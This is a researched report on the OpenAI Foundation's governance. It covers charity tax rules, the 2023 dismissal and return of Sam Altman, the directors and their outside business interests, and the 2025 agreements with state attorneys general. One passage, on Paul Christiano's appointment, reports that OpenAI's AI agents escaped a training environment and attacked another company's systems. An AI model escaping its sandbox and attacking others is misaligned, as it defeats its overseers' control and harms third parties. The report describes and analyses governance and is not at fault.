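A private foundation must pay out an average of 5% of its assets each year in grants and certain other expenses, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *When Salaries Are Bigger Than Grants*. The rule does not apply to the OpenAI Foundation, which is a public charity despite its name. The Chronicle's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) put the foundation's assets at roughly $130 billion, on which a 5% payout would be about $6.5 billion a year.

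Another rule bars most transactions between a private foundation and its insiders, such as major donors and directors, even on fair terms. One exception lets the foundation pay them reasonably for necessary services. A public charity may generally do business with its insiders if it does not overpay them.

Section 4943 of the Internal Revenue Code limits how much of a business a private foundation can own. The foundation and its insiders together may generally hold no more than 20% of a company's voting stock, or 35% if unrelated people effectively control the company. If insiders already own 12%, for example, the foundation can usually hold only 8%. A foundation that receives too much stock as a gift normally has five years to dispose of the excess. After that, it faces a tax of 10% of the excess's value, and a further 200% if it still does not sell.

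In 2018, Congress added an exception as section 4943(g). Newman's Own Foundation had sought the change because it had inherited the food company founded by the actor Paul Newman and would otherwise have had to give up most of it. A foundation may now keep a whole business if it meets these conditions:

- The foundation holds all of the voting stock and did not buy any of its interest in the business.
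- The business pays its entire net operating income to the foundation within 120 days of the end of the tax year, apart from a reasonable reserve.
- No substantial contributor to the foundation, or relative of one, is a director, officer, manager, employee or contractor of the business, or owes it money.
- A majority of the foundation's directors are neither directors nor officers of the business, nor relatives of a substantial contributor.

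The last condition limits the overlap between the two boards. On a foundation board of nine, at least five must have no seat on the company's board, no post as a company officer and no family tie to a substantial contributor. The other four may all sit on the company's board. If that board has seven seats, they would form a majority there but a minority on the foundation's board, which decides whether to replace the company's directors.

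The OpenAI Foundation does not need the exception in section 4943(g), because the limit on business holdings does not apply to an ordinary public charity. The foundation could not meet the exception's conditions anyway, because it owned about 26% of the company in January 2026, and all but one of its directors also sat on the company's board.

### How California separated charities from health insurers

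In the 1990s, several of California's nonprofit health insurers wanted to become for-profit companies so they could raise money from investors. Their assets belonged to charity, and a charity that leaves a business must keep its value for charitable purposes. The insurers could sell or convert their operations, but the proceeds could not go to their managers or new stockholders.

Health Net's conversion to a for-profit company in 1992 created the California Wellness Foundation. In 1993, Blue Cross of California instead moved most of its business into a new for-profit company, WellPoint, and sold about a fifth of the stock to the public. Because the parent was still a nonprofit, Blue Cross argued at first that it had not converted and so did not have to hand its assets to a new charity. State regulators, legislators and consumer groups objected. In 1996, Blue Cross completed a full conversion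 that created two charities, the California Endowment and the California HealthCare Foundation, with about $3 billion between them.

The new charities' boards were separate from the insurers'. The HealthCare Foundation initially received most of WellPoint's stock, but it had to sell this gradually and pass 80% of the proceeds to the Endowment. Its wealth therefore depended less on WellPoint each year. Agreements also restricted how it could vote the shares it still held. California also passed a law on later conversions (Health and Safety Code section 1399.70 and following). It requires a charity that receives a health plan's assets, and the charity's directors, to be independent of the plan's influence or control.

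Critics of OpenAI's restructuring often cite these cases. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that they established that a nonprofit's assets belong to the public and that independent governance must protect them. She objected that OpenAI's charity and company have largely the same directors and are tied together "not just at the hips but at the ankles". The conversions are a natural precedent for her because they took place in the same state and involved very large sums.

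A separate board has practical advantages. Its directors can sell the company's stock when that suits the charity, even if the sale lowers the share price. They can also pay for research that embarrasses the company. A director who sits on both boards has reasons to avoid doing either.

But the health charities gave up control of the insurers in exchange for money. The California Endowment could fund clinics but had no say in which patients WellPoint covered. The same arrangement would defeat the purpose of a charity that exists to influence how a company behaves. Such a charity could instead keep its power to appoint the company's directors and fill most of its own board with people who have no role at the company. Section 4943(g) requires that kind of board majority of private foundations that use the exception.

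## OpenAI's board before and after November 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit kept control of its business, unlike the California health charities that gave up control for money. How well the nonprofit uses that control depends on its directors. In November 2023, the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him within five days. Nearly all the directors left afterward.

### The board before the crisis

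Altman, Elon Musk and several others founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit funded by donations. Altman and Musk were the board's first co-chairs, and the sitting directors chose new ones. In 2017 the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy pledged $30 million to OpenAI and obtained a board seat for its head, Holden Karnofsky. Musk left the board in 2018 and Karnofsky in 2021.

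Donations could not pay for the computing power that OpenAI's research needed, so in 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control and sold stakes in it. The investors received no board seats. Microsoft eventually put in $13 billion and owned 49% of the subsidiary. Digital Planet, a research programme at Tufts University, points out that Microsoft had no right to the board seats that such an investor would have in a typical corporation. OpenAI also capped the first investors' profits at about 100 times their investment.

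A 2019 rule also limited directors' financial stakes in the for-profit arm. Only a minority of directors could hold a stake at any one time, according to a press article that a reader of The Free Press quoted, and only directors without one could vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. The rule did not stop directors from owning shares in OpenAI's suppliers or customers.

At the start of 2023 the board had nine members. Three worked for OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, its president and the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The other six were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, an entrepreneur; Helen Toner, who worked on technology policy at Georgetown University; Reid Hoffman, a venture capitalist; Shivon Zilis, an executive at Musk's company Neuralink; and Will Hurd, a former congressman.

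Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd left between March and July, and the board did not replace them. Futurism's *Diversity Fire* names the six who remained. Employees now held half the seats, and a majority required four votes, down from five on the board of nine.

McCauley later testified about this period in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), she said she increasingly doubted that the nonprofit's board was meaningfully overseeing the for-profit arm, at a time when she expected the stakes for AI safety to rise sharply.

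### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, D'Angelo, McCauley, Toner and Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman and remove Brockman from the board. Stokel-Walker (2026) recalls in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* that they announced Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. They gave no examples. The decision reportedly surprised Microsoft and the other investors.

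The directors had the legal power to remove Altman. Investors had no board seats, and no stockholder could vote directors off the nonprofit's board. But employees and Microsoft could pressure the directors into reversing the decision. More than 90% of the staff demanded that Altman return and the board resign, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024), and threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. If they had left, the nonprofit would have controlled a company with almost no staff.

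Four days after the dismissal, the two sides reached an agreement. The directors still had some bargaining power because only they could appoint their successors. Altman asked for a seat and did not get one (Confino, 2023). D'Angelo stayed on. McCauley, Toner and Sutskever left, although Sutskever had changed his mind and signed the employees' letter.

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Its lawyers examined 30,000 documents, held dozens of interviews, and blamed a "breakdown in trust" between Altman and the old board, according to Fortune (2024). They found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. They also found that the directors had moved quickly, without warning important stakeholders or giving Altman a chance to answer their concerns. Axios' *AI's destiny* (2024) points out that OpenAI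 published only a short summary of the investigation, so outsiders cannot judge whether the dismissal was justified.

### From three directors to eleven

The new board began with three members: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, as chair; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo. According to Fortune (2023), Microsoft received an observer seat, which let it attend meetings but not vote. It gave up the seat in July 2024.

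In March 2024, Altman rejoined the board along with three new directors: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, then chief executive of the grocery delivery company Instacart. Paul Nakasone and Zico Kolter joined that summer, bringing the board to nine members. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, noted at the time that seven of the nine had joined within the past year.

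The financier Adebayo Ogunlesi joined in January 2025. Simo took a senior job at OpenAI later that year and is no longer a director, and Summers resigned in November. The remaining eight appear in Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026). Two bank executives joined in July 2026 and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano in September, so the OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, has eleven directors:

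| Director | Joined | Career | Nonprofit experience | Seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor (chair) | 2023 | Former co-chief executive of Salesforce; runs the AI start-up Sierra | Lead donor, with his wife, to a charity for local public schools | Both boards |
| Sam Altman | 2015; returned 2024 | Chief executive of OpenAI | Backs OpenResearch, a research nonprofit | Both boards |
| Adam D'Angelo | 2018 | Chief executive of Quora; former chief technology officer of Facebook | OpenAI's own board | Both boards |
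| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | 2024 | Oncologist; developed cancer drugs at Genentech | Ran the Gates Foundation, 2014–2020; former chancellor of a public university | Both boards |
| Nicole Seligman | 2024 | Litigator; former general counsel of Sony | Chairs a homelessness charity and co-chairs an animal hospital | Both boards |
| Paul Nakasone | 2024 | Retired general; led the National Security Agency | Founded a national security institute at Vanderbilt University | Both boards |
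| Zico Kolter | 2024 | Heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University | University research | Foundation; observer at the company |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | 2025 | Investment banker; founded Global Infrastructure Partners | Family foundation with about $17.5 million | Both boards |
| David Vélez | 2026 | Founded and runs the digital bank Nubank | Has pledged to give away most of his wealth | Both boards |
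| Robin Vince | 2026 | Chairman and chief executive of the bank BNY | None reported | Both boards |
| Paul Christiano | 2026 | Led alignment research at OpenAI, 2017–2021; US government adviser on AI | Founded the Alignment Research Center | Foundation; observer at the company |

OpenAI was considering a stock market listing when it appointed two banking CEOs, Vélez and Vince, to its board. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, called the appointments the clearest sign so far from OpenAI's governance that it was preparing to list. Vélez was once a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, and Vince spent 26 years at Goldman Sachs, according to *AI丨OpenAI董事局添兩名金融界巨頭* in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞.

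Christiano's appointment, by contrast, brought in a specialist in alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years, and wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to make it acceptably small. He asked outsiders to judge OpenAI by results they could verify, and said that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of its safety practices. He remains a government adviser, but the OpenAI Foundation says that in that job he will stay out of matters involving OpenAI and out of all model evaluations.

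OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general required it to add, by late October 2026, a second director with no vote at the company. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical web page assessing the agreement's first year, calls Christiano's appointment the bare minimum. It suggests that OpenAI may have wanted good publicity after its AI agents escaped a training environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Christiano now has a vote at the Foundation and a seat on its Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a model's release.

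### Who compared the board with a traditional one

The closest comparison with ordinary technology company boards comes from the days after Altman's return. *OpenAI Exposes the Clash of Governing Money and Mission*, an Advisor Perspectives column dated 1 December 2023, describes a new board that "more closely resembles the traditional corporate mold". The columnist was referring to the arrival of "establishment figures", namely Taylor, a well-regarded technology executive, and Summers, a prominent economist. The column compares the board with those of large companies in general, not technology companies in particular.

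Kevin Roose of The New York Times had made a similar point the week Altman returned, in a column available on Portside as *A.I. Belongs to the Capitalists Now*. He called the new directors "the kinds of business leaders you'd expect" to oversee a powerful commercial technology. He described the directors who left as part of an older mix of academics, futurists and computer scientists who wanted to protect AI from market forces. Roose expected "more traditional governance" to reassure companies that relied on OpenAI's products. He also thought cautious directors would no longer be able to shut the company down in an instant, as the old board could.

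In December 2023, Thorbecke wrote about the lack of women and people of colour on OpenAI's board in a CNN article, *OpenAI's technology is upending our everyday lives*. She wrote that two of the three directors "largely fit the mold" of a Silicon Valley "tech bro". Two members of Congress had written to OpenAI about the same problem, and Taylor replied that he and his colleagues were committed to forming a diverse board. Two of the six directors before the crisis were women, as are two of the eleven today.

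After the appointments of March 2024, Palazzolo wrote in *What To Make of OpenAI's New Board; The Startup Tackling Karpathy's Vision* that the board had moved away from its origins as "a quirky group of academics and techies" and towards people with business and governance experience. All these writers judged the board mainly by its members' careers.

### How far the comparison holds

They have a point about the directors' careers. Seven of the eleven directors have worked mainly in business, finance or corporate law, and Desmond-Hellmann spent part of her career at a drug company. The proportion is higher on the board of OpenAI Group, the company that runs the business, because Kolter and Christiano have no vote there. The same seven people hold seven of its nine votes.

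Directors' careers alone do not distinguish a technology board from a charity's. The study of nonprofit boards in Omaha found that prominent American charities also recruit many chief executives and donors, and Desmond-Hellmann and Seligman have more experience of running or overseeing charities than most technology directors. But nine of the OpenAI Foundation's eleven directors also help run the large business it controls, which would be unusual at an ordinary charity. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported in January 2026 that this overlap worried leaders of other nonprofits, who thought it blurred the line between philanthropy and corporate power.

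Some of OpenAI's stated reasons for choosing directors resemble those of ordinary technology companies. Taylor praised Vélez and Vince for having "used technology to reshape financial services" and said their experience would matter as OpenAI served more businesses. Mark Zuckerberg welcomed two new Meta directors in 2025 in much the same terms. OpenAI chose Seligman and Desmond-Hellmann partly for their experience with complicated regulation, another common reason at technology companies. In choosing Christiano, however, the Foundation said it wanted people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions" about safety. Nobody on Meta's board has made a career of studying the harm the company's products might do.

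OpenAI's directors get their seats differently from those of an ordinary technology company. The Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group through a special class of stock and can replace them at any time. Investors have no seats of their own, although investors in start-ups that have raised far less money negotiate for two or three. Altman also has far less control over OpenAI than Zuckerberg has over Meta. He has one of eleven votes on the board that chooses OpenAI's directors, and the other members can dismiss him.

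Altman may have more influence than his one vote suggests. The first three directors of the new board took their seats under a deal to bring him back, and they or their successors chose everyone who came later. Every director also knows that the last time the board dismissed him, he was reinstated under a new board. Mak Yuen Teen, a governance specialist at the National University of Singapore, warned in a Reuters article that TechCentral carried on 23 November 2023 that the board could become "a rubber stamp".

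Company stock influences OpenAI's board less than it does Meta's. Altman holds no equity in OpenAI, and before the crisis OpenAI said its independent directors held none either, which was how it defined independence. Several directors do, however, have interests in companies that do business with OpenAI.

### Directors' interests in other companies

Many details of these interests emerged from *Musk v. Altman*. Musk had given $38 million to OpenAI in its early years and accused Altman and Brockman of turning it into a moneymaking business behind his back. An advisory jury sided with OpenAI in spring 2026, and the judge accepted the verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

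Each side also called specialists on nonprofit governance. Musk's lawyers called David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, who testified on topics including directors' independence and their relationship with the chief executive. Local News Matters reports that OpenAI called three experts to rebut him.

*OpenAI Report Card* uses court documents and press reports to describe three cases:

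| Company | Business with OpenAI | Who has an interest |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebras, which makes AI chips | A $20 billion contract, signed about two months after the October 2025 agreement with California | Altman, D'Angelo and Brockman own shares |
| Helion, which is developing fusion power | Talks about selling electricity to OpenAI | Altman has a stake of about $1.7 billion |
| Sierra, which sells AI agents for customer service | Belongs to OpenAI's "Frontier Partner" programme | Taylor is its chief executive |

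The same critics say Altman's stakes in about nine companies that deal with OpenAI are worth more than $2 billion in total. A committee of the House of Representatives has opened an investigation, and ten state attorneys general have asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US stock markets, to look into his dealings before OpenAI lists its shares.

These interests can create a sharper conflict than owning stock in the company. A Meta director with Meta shares gains when Meta does well. If OpenAI agreed to pay too much for Helion's electricity, Altman could gain at OpenAI's expense. The 2019 rule on financial stakes would not have covered this, because it applied only to stakes in OpenAI's for-profit arm.

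The critics call the deals a "pattern of self-dealing", but shareholdings alone do not prove that, since directors with no personal interest in a deal can approve it. The critics name only two current directors, Altman and D'Angelo, as owners of Cerebras shares, so OpenAI may well have had enough other directors to decide on the contract. They do not say who approved it or on what terms, and they include no reply from OpenAI.

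If OpenAI lists its shares, Taylor's independence could depend on which stock exchange it picks. If Sierra pays OpenAI to use its models, the payments would probably be a very small share of OpenAI's revenue, the measure Nasdaq uses, but they could easily exceed the New York Stock Exchange's limit, which depends on Sierra's revenue. D'Angelo's shares in Cerebras probably wouldn't affect his independence under either exchange's rules, unless he controlled Cerebras or was one of its executives.

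### The case for experienced executives

The dismissal is the main evidence in favour of appointing directors with more business experience. Glass Lewis, a firm that advises investors on corporate governance, described the old board during the crisis as small, with expertise "focused almost entirely on emerging technology risk". That suited a research organisation, but by 2023 OpenAI had a product that millions of people used and a $13 billion investor. Glass Lewis accepted that the directors may have been doing their duty by putting safety first, but said they seemed not to understand what employees and investors wanted, and so did not see how much damage the decision would do.

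Even directors who take the dangers of AI very seriously can learn from how the board handled Altman's dismissal. Someone who had replaced a chief executive before might have secured senior managers' support in advance, spoken to Microsoft, and prepared a public explanation. Fortune (2023) reported that governance experts thought the board had overseen chaos instead of an orderly transition, whether or not dismissing him was right.

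In *3 problems with the new OpenAI board and what the company needs* (MacLellan, 2023), specialists in board recruitment also said that the three-member replacement board was too small and needed people who understood AI, the law, cybersecurity and countries outside the United States. OpenAI's later appointments cover much of this list. Kolter and Christiano know AI, Seligman is a lawyer, Nakasone led the military's cyber command, and Vélez built his bank in Latin America. On this view, the board is now broader than both the one that dismissed Altman and the one that first replaced it.

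Experience of this kind does not show that a director would accept a large loss for the mission. The Advisor Perspectives columnist doubted that any board could oversee Altman and his highly paid, devoted employees.

Some investors have the opposite worry. Fried (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Put Prophets Before Profits*, argues that "mission" directors control both companies, may own little or no stock, and do not answer to investors. His example is Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker that Unilever bought in 2000. The deal let independent directors, who chose their own successors, protect the brand's social mission whatever it cost Unilever. Fried calls the result a spectacular failure and thinks OpenAI's investors run a similar risk.

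Fried considers the directors' legal duties and who can remove them, while the writers who called the board traditional considered the directors' careers. OpenAI's board could worry both, because a group of bankers and technology executives has the legal power to put a charitable mission ahead of investors' profits.

### The "amoral drift" argument

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, argues that OpenAI's structure guarded against the wrong people. The term "amoral drift" comes from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who used it for the tendency of listed companies to give up their social commitments even when many stockholders support those commitments.

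Suppose a company's shares trade at only $100 because it refuses to sell a profitable but polluting product. A bidder who plans to sell the product offers $110 a share. A stockholder with 100 of the company's 100 million shares would gain $1,000 by accepting, and her refusal would almost certainly not stop the takeover. She does not feel responsible for the pollution, so she accepts, and others in her position do the same. Directors who foresee this may start selling the product themselves to keep the bidder away. Many directors also believe the law requires them to maximise the value of the shares.

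Hart and Zingales suggest several defences, including charter provisions, shares with extra votes, and boards like those of charitable foundations, all of which move power away from ordinary stockholders. OpenAI had already gone further in this direction than most companies, because its nonprofit had no stockholders.

The chapter attributes the danger instead to "superstakeholders," employees and suppliers who are essential to a company and also stand to share in its profits. An ordinary stockholder who dislikes a decision can sell her shares without disrupting the company, but OpenAI's engineers could quit, and they were in such demand that they had little fear of unemployment. Microsoft was both a large investor and the supplier of OpenAI's computing power. Altman once said that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off access to its servers.

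Employees also had a financial reason to want Altman back, whatever they thought of the mission. In February 2024, OpenAI completed a deal that let them sell shares to the investment firm Thrive Capital at a price that valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. After the board dismissed Altman, outside investors had begun to back out of buying employees' shares and considered valuing OpenAI's equity at zero.

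If the chapter is right, replacing the directors with even more committed ones would not have helped. A board of only safety researchers would have faced the same threat from the same people. Turning the nonprofit into a public benefit corporation would not have helped either, since that form changes what directors may consider but leaves employees and suppliers just as powerful.

The chapter describes its account of November 2023 as partly speculation, and another explanation is plausible. In their letter to the board, employees complained that the directors had given no evidence for their accusations, and WilmerHale found that the directors had acted in haste. Perhaps fewer employees would have revolted if the board had explained itself. Money and anger at the board's silence could both have driven the revolt, and the events do not show how much each contributed. Separating their effects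 would require another dispute, one in which the board gave convincing reasons.

To weaken the financial motive, the chapter considers granting employees more shares if the company meets safety goals and fewer if it has accidents. But safety is hard to measure, and the board measuring it might itself have drifted from the mission. The chapter suggests having an outside body, such as Anthropic's trust, judge safety instead. Another problem is that share awards of this kind usually pay out after three years, while some dangers might take decades to appear.

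Alternatively, a company could raise money through special debt and pay its staff and suppliers in cash. Under one design, investors are repaid only if the company fails to meet its social goals. Under another, their debt turns into stock if the founders abandon the mission, which would shrink everyone else's share of the company. Both designs would impose a financial cost on the people most likely to push the company away from its mission. But the lenders would have to accept a lower return for the sake of the mission, and according to the chapter, there are probably too few of them to meet the enormous cost of developing advanced AI.

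## The 2025 agreements that bind OpenAI's two boards

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to end its nonprofit's control of the business. A new public benefit corporation would run the company, while the nonprofit kept some stock and funded charitable work in health care, education and science. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, oversee charitable assets and could have asked a court to stop the plan.

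OpenAI retreated in May 2025. In a letter, OpenAI (2025) told California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, that the nonprofit would stay in control and also become a significant shareholder. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated 27 October, sets out the terms that Bonta and OpenAI agreed after months of negotiation. The next day, Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, issued a Statement of No Objection on very similar terms. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) summarises that statement. OpenAI completed the restructuring the same day. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group, a PBC.

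### What the nonprofit gained and gave up

Under the old structure, OpenAI capped its investors' profits, and anything above the caps belonged to the nonprofit. The new company has ordinary stock without caps. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation received a 26% stake, then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft got roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors got the remaining 47%. The Foundation also holds a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

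Whether this was a fair exchange depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. The caps would have mattered only if OpenAI made enormous profits, in which case most of the money would have gone to the nonprofit. Obsolete, a newsletter about AI and capitalism, describes a scenario in which OpenAI is worth $30.9 trillion and the caps limit Microsoft to less than 1% of that. If OpenAI does only moderately well, the Foundation is probably better off with its 26%. Altman defended the change by arguing that the caps suited a world with one dominant AI developer, not one with many.

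The Foundation is now the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the Foundation's tax filing for 2025. The Foundation began that year with about $14 million and ended it with $140.2 billion of OpenAI stock and rights to another $26.8 billion. It gave away about $41 million during the year.

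As a public charity, the Foundation does not have to pay out 5% of its assets each year, which would be about $8.4 billion. *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) announced an initial commitment of $25 billion to health research and to protecting society from the risks of AI, but gave no timetable. In March 2026, the Foundation said it would spend at least $1 billion over the following year.

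### Appointing and removing the company's directors

The Foundation controls OpenAI Group through its Class N stock. As long as it holds that stock, its board alone appoints the company's directors and can also remove them. The memorandum lets the Foundation's board decide whether to give up the stock and sets no conditions for doing so.

Other stockholders can also remove directors, although they cannot choose the replacements. The company's certificate of incorporation lets stockholders dismiss directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months, according to the *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a coalition of advocates and former OpenAI employees that opposed the restructuring. On the present board of nine, the limit is three directors.

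Such a vote would be hard to win. If every share carries one vote and the Foundation votes its 26% against, about 90% of the remaining shares must vote in favor. If new share issues cut the Foundation's stake to 15%, that figure would fall to about 78%. The company's directors therefore have some reason to care what large investors think, but much less reason than directors whom investors elect.

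The chief executive, Sam Altman, has separate protection. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026) reports that under bylaws from October 2025, dismissing him requires the votes of two thirds of the company's nonemployee directors. With eight such directors, that means six votes, so any three can block a dismissal. In 2023, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board was enough. The Foundation could still replace company directors who refused to dismiss Altman, but those same directors and their colleagues would cast most of the votes on replacing them.

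### Decisions that need the Foundation's consent

The Foundation's power to appoint directors would be worth little if the company could rewrite its charter or create new voting stock. The memorandum therefore requires the Foundation's written approval before OpenAI Group does any of the following:

- amends its corporate governance guidelines;
- changes the public benefit named in its charter;
- sells the company or a material part of its assets;
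- issues more Class N stock;
- creates other stock that votes on the election of directors, with some exceptions for Class B common stock;
- changes its charter or bylaws in a way that hurts the holder of Class N stock more than other stockholders.

The memorandum does not define a "material" sale and leaves the details to other documents. The list of decisions that need the Foundation's approval includes selling the company but omits most business decisions, such as signing a $20 billion contract for chips. Under the old structure, the nonprofit had authority over the management of the whole business.

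OpenAI Group must also publish the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles separate from its corporate charter. In it, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI does, and to help that project instead. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Not For Private Gain welcomed the promise, but pointed out that it would be legally binding only if it were in the company's certificate of incorporation. OpenAI has not explained how it would decide whether a project was close enough.

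### The mission-only rule

On most subjects, the directors of OpenAI Group balance stockholders' interests against other interests, like the directors of any PBC. On "safety and security issues", however, the company's charter requires them to consider only the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. If six more months of safety testing would cost stockholders $40 million, for example, the directors must ignore the loss.

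Directors can still consider commercial arguments when they bear on the mission. A director might sincerely believe that OpenAI cannot make AGI beneficial if it falls behind its competitors, and vote for an early release for that reason. The mission's wording would not clearly rule this out. Lévesque (2026) points out in *Public Good or Private Gain?* that the leading AI companies all claim to benefit humanity while competing with one another.

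Neither state has published a full definition of a safety and security issue. The memorandum includes everything the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) decides in that role, but it does not say what else counts. Releasing a model that could help with cyberattacks surely counts, but a military contract, the budget for monitoring AI agents or a campaign against a safety law might not. Not For Private Gain regretted that the rule does not explicitly cover lobbying.

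*OpenAI Report Card* also objects that OpenAI dropped explicit references to safety from its mission statement during the restructuring. The memorandum ties both boards to the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, so different wording elsewhere should not change the directors' duty.

### The Safety and Security Committee

The SSC is a committee of the Foundation's board that reviews how OpenAI develops and releases its models. It can require the company to reduce a risk, and can halt a release even if the model falls within OpenAI's own risk limits. The memorandum also requires the Foundation and the company to have a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over company actions relating to safety and security.

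The committee's chair must sit on the Foundation's board and cannot sit on the company's. The chair, Zico Kolter, may attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees. He receives all the information the company's directors regularly receive, plus any additional safety information they get. He therefore has access to this information without owing a duty to stockholders. Under the memorandum, the committee's other members may sit on both boards.

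The contract with the company and a September 2024 resolution of the nonprofit's board define the committee's powers in more detail, but OpenAI has published neither, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company needs approval before a dangerous training run or only before a release. The memorandum refers to "model development and deployment", which suggests that the committee's powers cover training, but the only specific remedy it mentions is halting a release. The distinction matters because a model can do harm before anyone decides to release it, as OpenAI discovered in 2026.

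### Directors without a seat or a stake in the company

Within a year of the restructuring, at least one director besides the SSC's chair had to serve only on the Foundation's board. OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano to this seat on 9 September 2026, seven weeks before the deadline. The California memorandum calls for a "current" director, which could have meant somebody already on the board in 2025, but *OpenAI Report Card*, though critical of OpenAI, accepts that his appointment met the requirement. The memorandum did not require this director to know anything about AI safety.

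Most of the company's directors must also be independent. They may not be employees or managers, or have any "relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment". But the company's own board decides which relationships meet that test, and the memorandum, unlike stock exchange rules, sets no financial limits.

The number of independent directors depends heavily on how strictly the board applies this test. Only Altman is an employee, so eight of the nine company directors could qualify. Critics question the independence of five of them, who run businesses that are OpenAI customers or could gain from its work. Obsolete reported such concerns about Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Adebayo Ogunlesi. Not For Private Gain (2026) added David Vélez and Robin Vince, whose companies OpenAI features on its website as customers. If all five failed the test, only three of the nine directors would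 be independent.

The company must also have committees for audit and risk, for pay, and for nominations and governance, each made up only of independent directors. As of September 2026, OpenAI had not publicly confirmed that these committees existed or said who sat on them.

### Training, reports and notice

Directors who sit on both boards must attend annual training on their separate duties, including when to put the charity first. The company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide the training.

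OpenAI Group must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year. This is stricter than Delaware's PBC law, which requires a statement only every two years and only to stockholders. But the memorandum does not specify what the report must contain, so a report with only favourable examples might meet the requirement.

Members of the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee must be available to meet Bonta's office twice a year, and senior company managers once a quarter. The Foundation must also give his office at least 21 days' notice before it consents to:

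- a change of control of the company;
- a change to the company's mission;
- a loss of the Foundation's sole right to appoint directors, or another material cut in its Class N rights;
- a move of either headquarters out of California.

The 21-day period begins only when the notice includes all the material facts. Bonta may hire experts to study the proposal at the Foundation's expense. He cannot veto the proposal himself, but he would have time to ask a court to intervene.

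### Who can enforce the promises

Bonta agreed not to object to the restructuring because OpenAI made these promises and supplied information he relied on. The superior court in San Francisco hears any dispute under the memorandum, and neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent. The memorandum sets no fines, so a judge would have to choose the remedy. It gives customers, donors and the public no right to sue.

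Delaware Attorney General Jennings represents the Foundation's beneficiaries, all of humanity, and could sue its directors for neglecting the mission. Obsolete notes that both attorneys general reserved the right to go to court over a breach of their conditions.

| Promise | Who must keep it | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Control through Class N stock | Both boards | The Foundation as stockholder; the attorneys general |
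| Consent to charter changes and sales | The company | The Foundation as stockholder; the attorneys general |
| Mission-only rule | The company's directors and the SSC | The Foundation, by replacing company directors; the attorneys general; possibly other stockholders, since the rule is in the company's charter |
| SSC's approval right and power to halt releases | The company | The Foundation, under its contract; the attorneys general |
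| Two directors outside the company board | The Foundation | The attorneys general |
| Independent majority and committees | The company's board | The Foundation, by replacing directors; the attorneys general |
| Training, public reports, meetings and notice | The Foundation and the company | The attorneys general |

An attorney general has more power over the Foundation than over the company, because charity law applies directly to the Foundation. Not For Private Gain argues that the attorneys general could act if the Foundation kept company directors who undermined the mission, or if the SSC let through a dangerous model for commercial reasons. To win, they would need evidence of the directors' reasons, so the coalition wants the committee to record its reasons when it makes each important decision.

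### The argument over shared directors

The Foundation can enforce several of these promises against the company, but nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. OpenAI says the overlap exists "to avoid fragmented governance" and to ensure the mission and commercial success advance together.

There are practical reasons for the two boards to share members. Directors of the company see its budgets and plans early, while a Foundation board with none of those directors would depend more on what the company chose to tell it. Two boards with different members might also give managers conflicting instructions. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI employee, told Obsolete that the overlap matters somewhat less because the Foundation's directors owe a legal duty to the mission, which the attorneys general can enforce.

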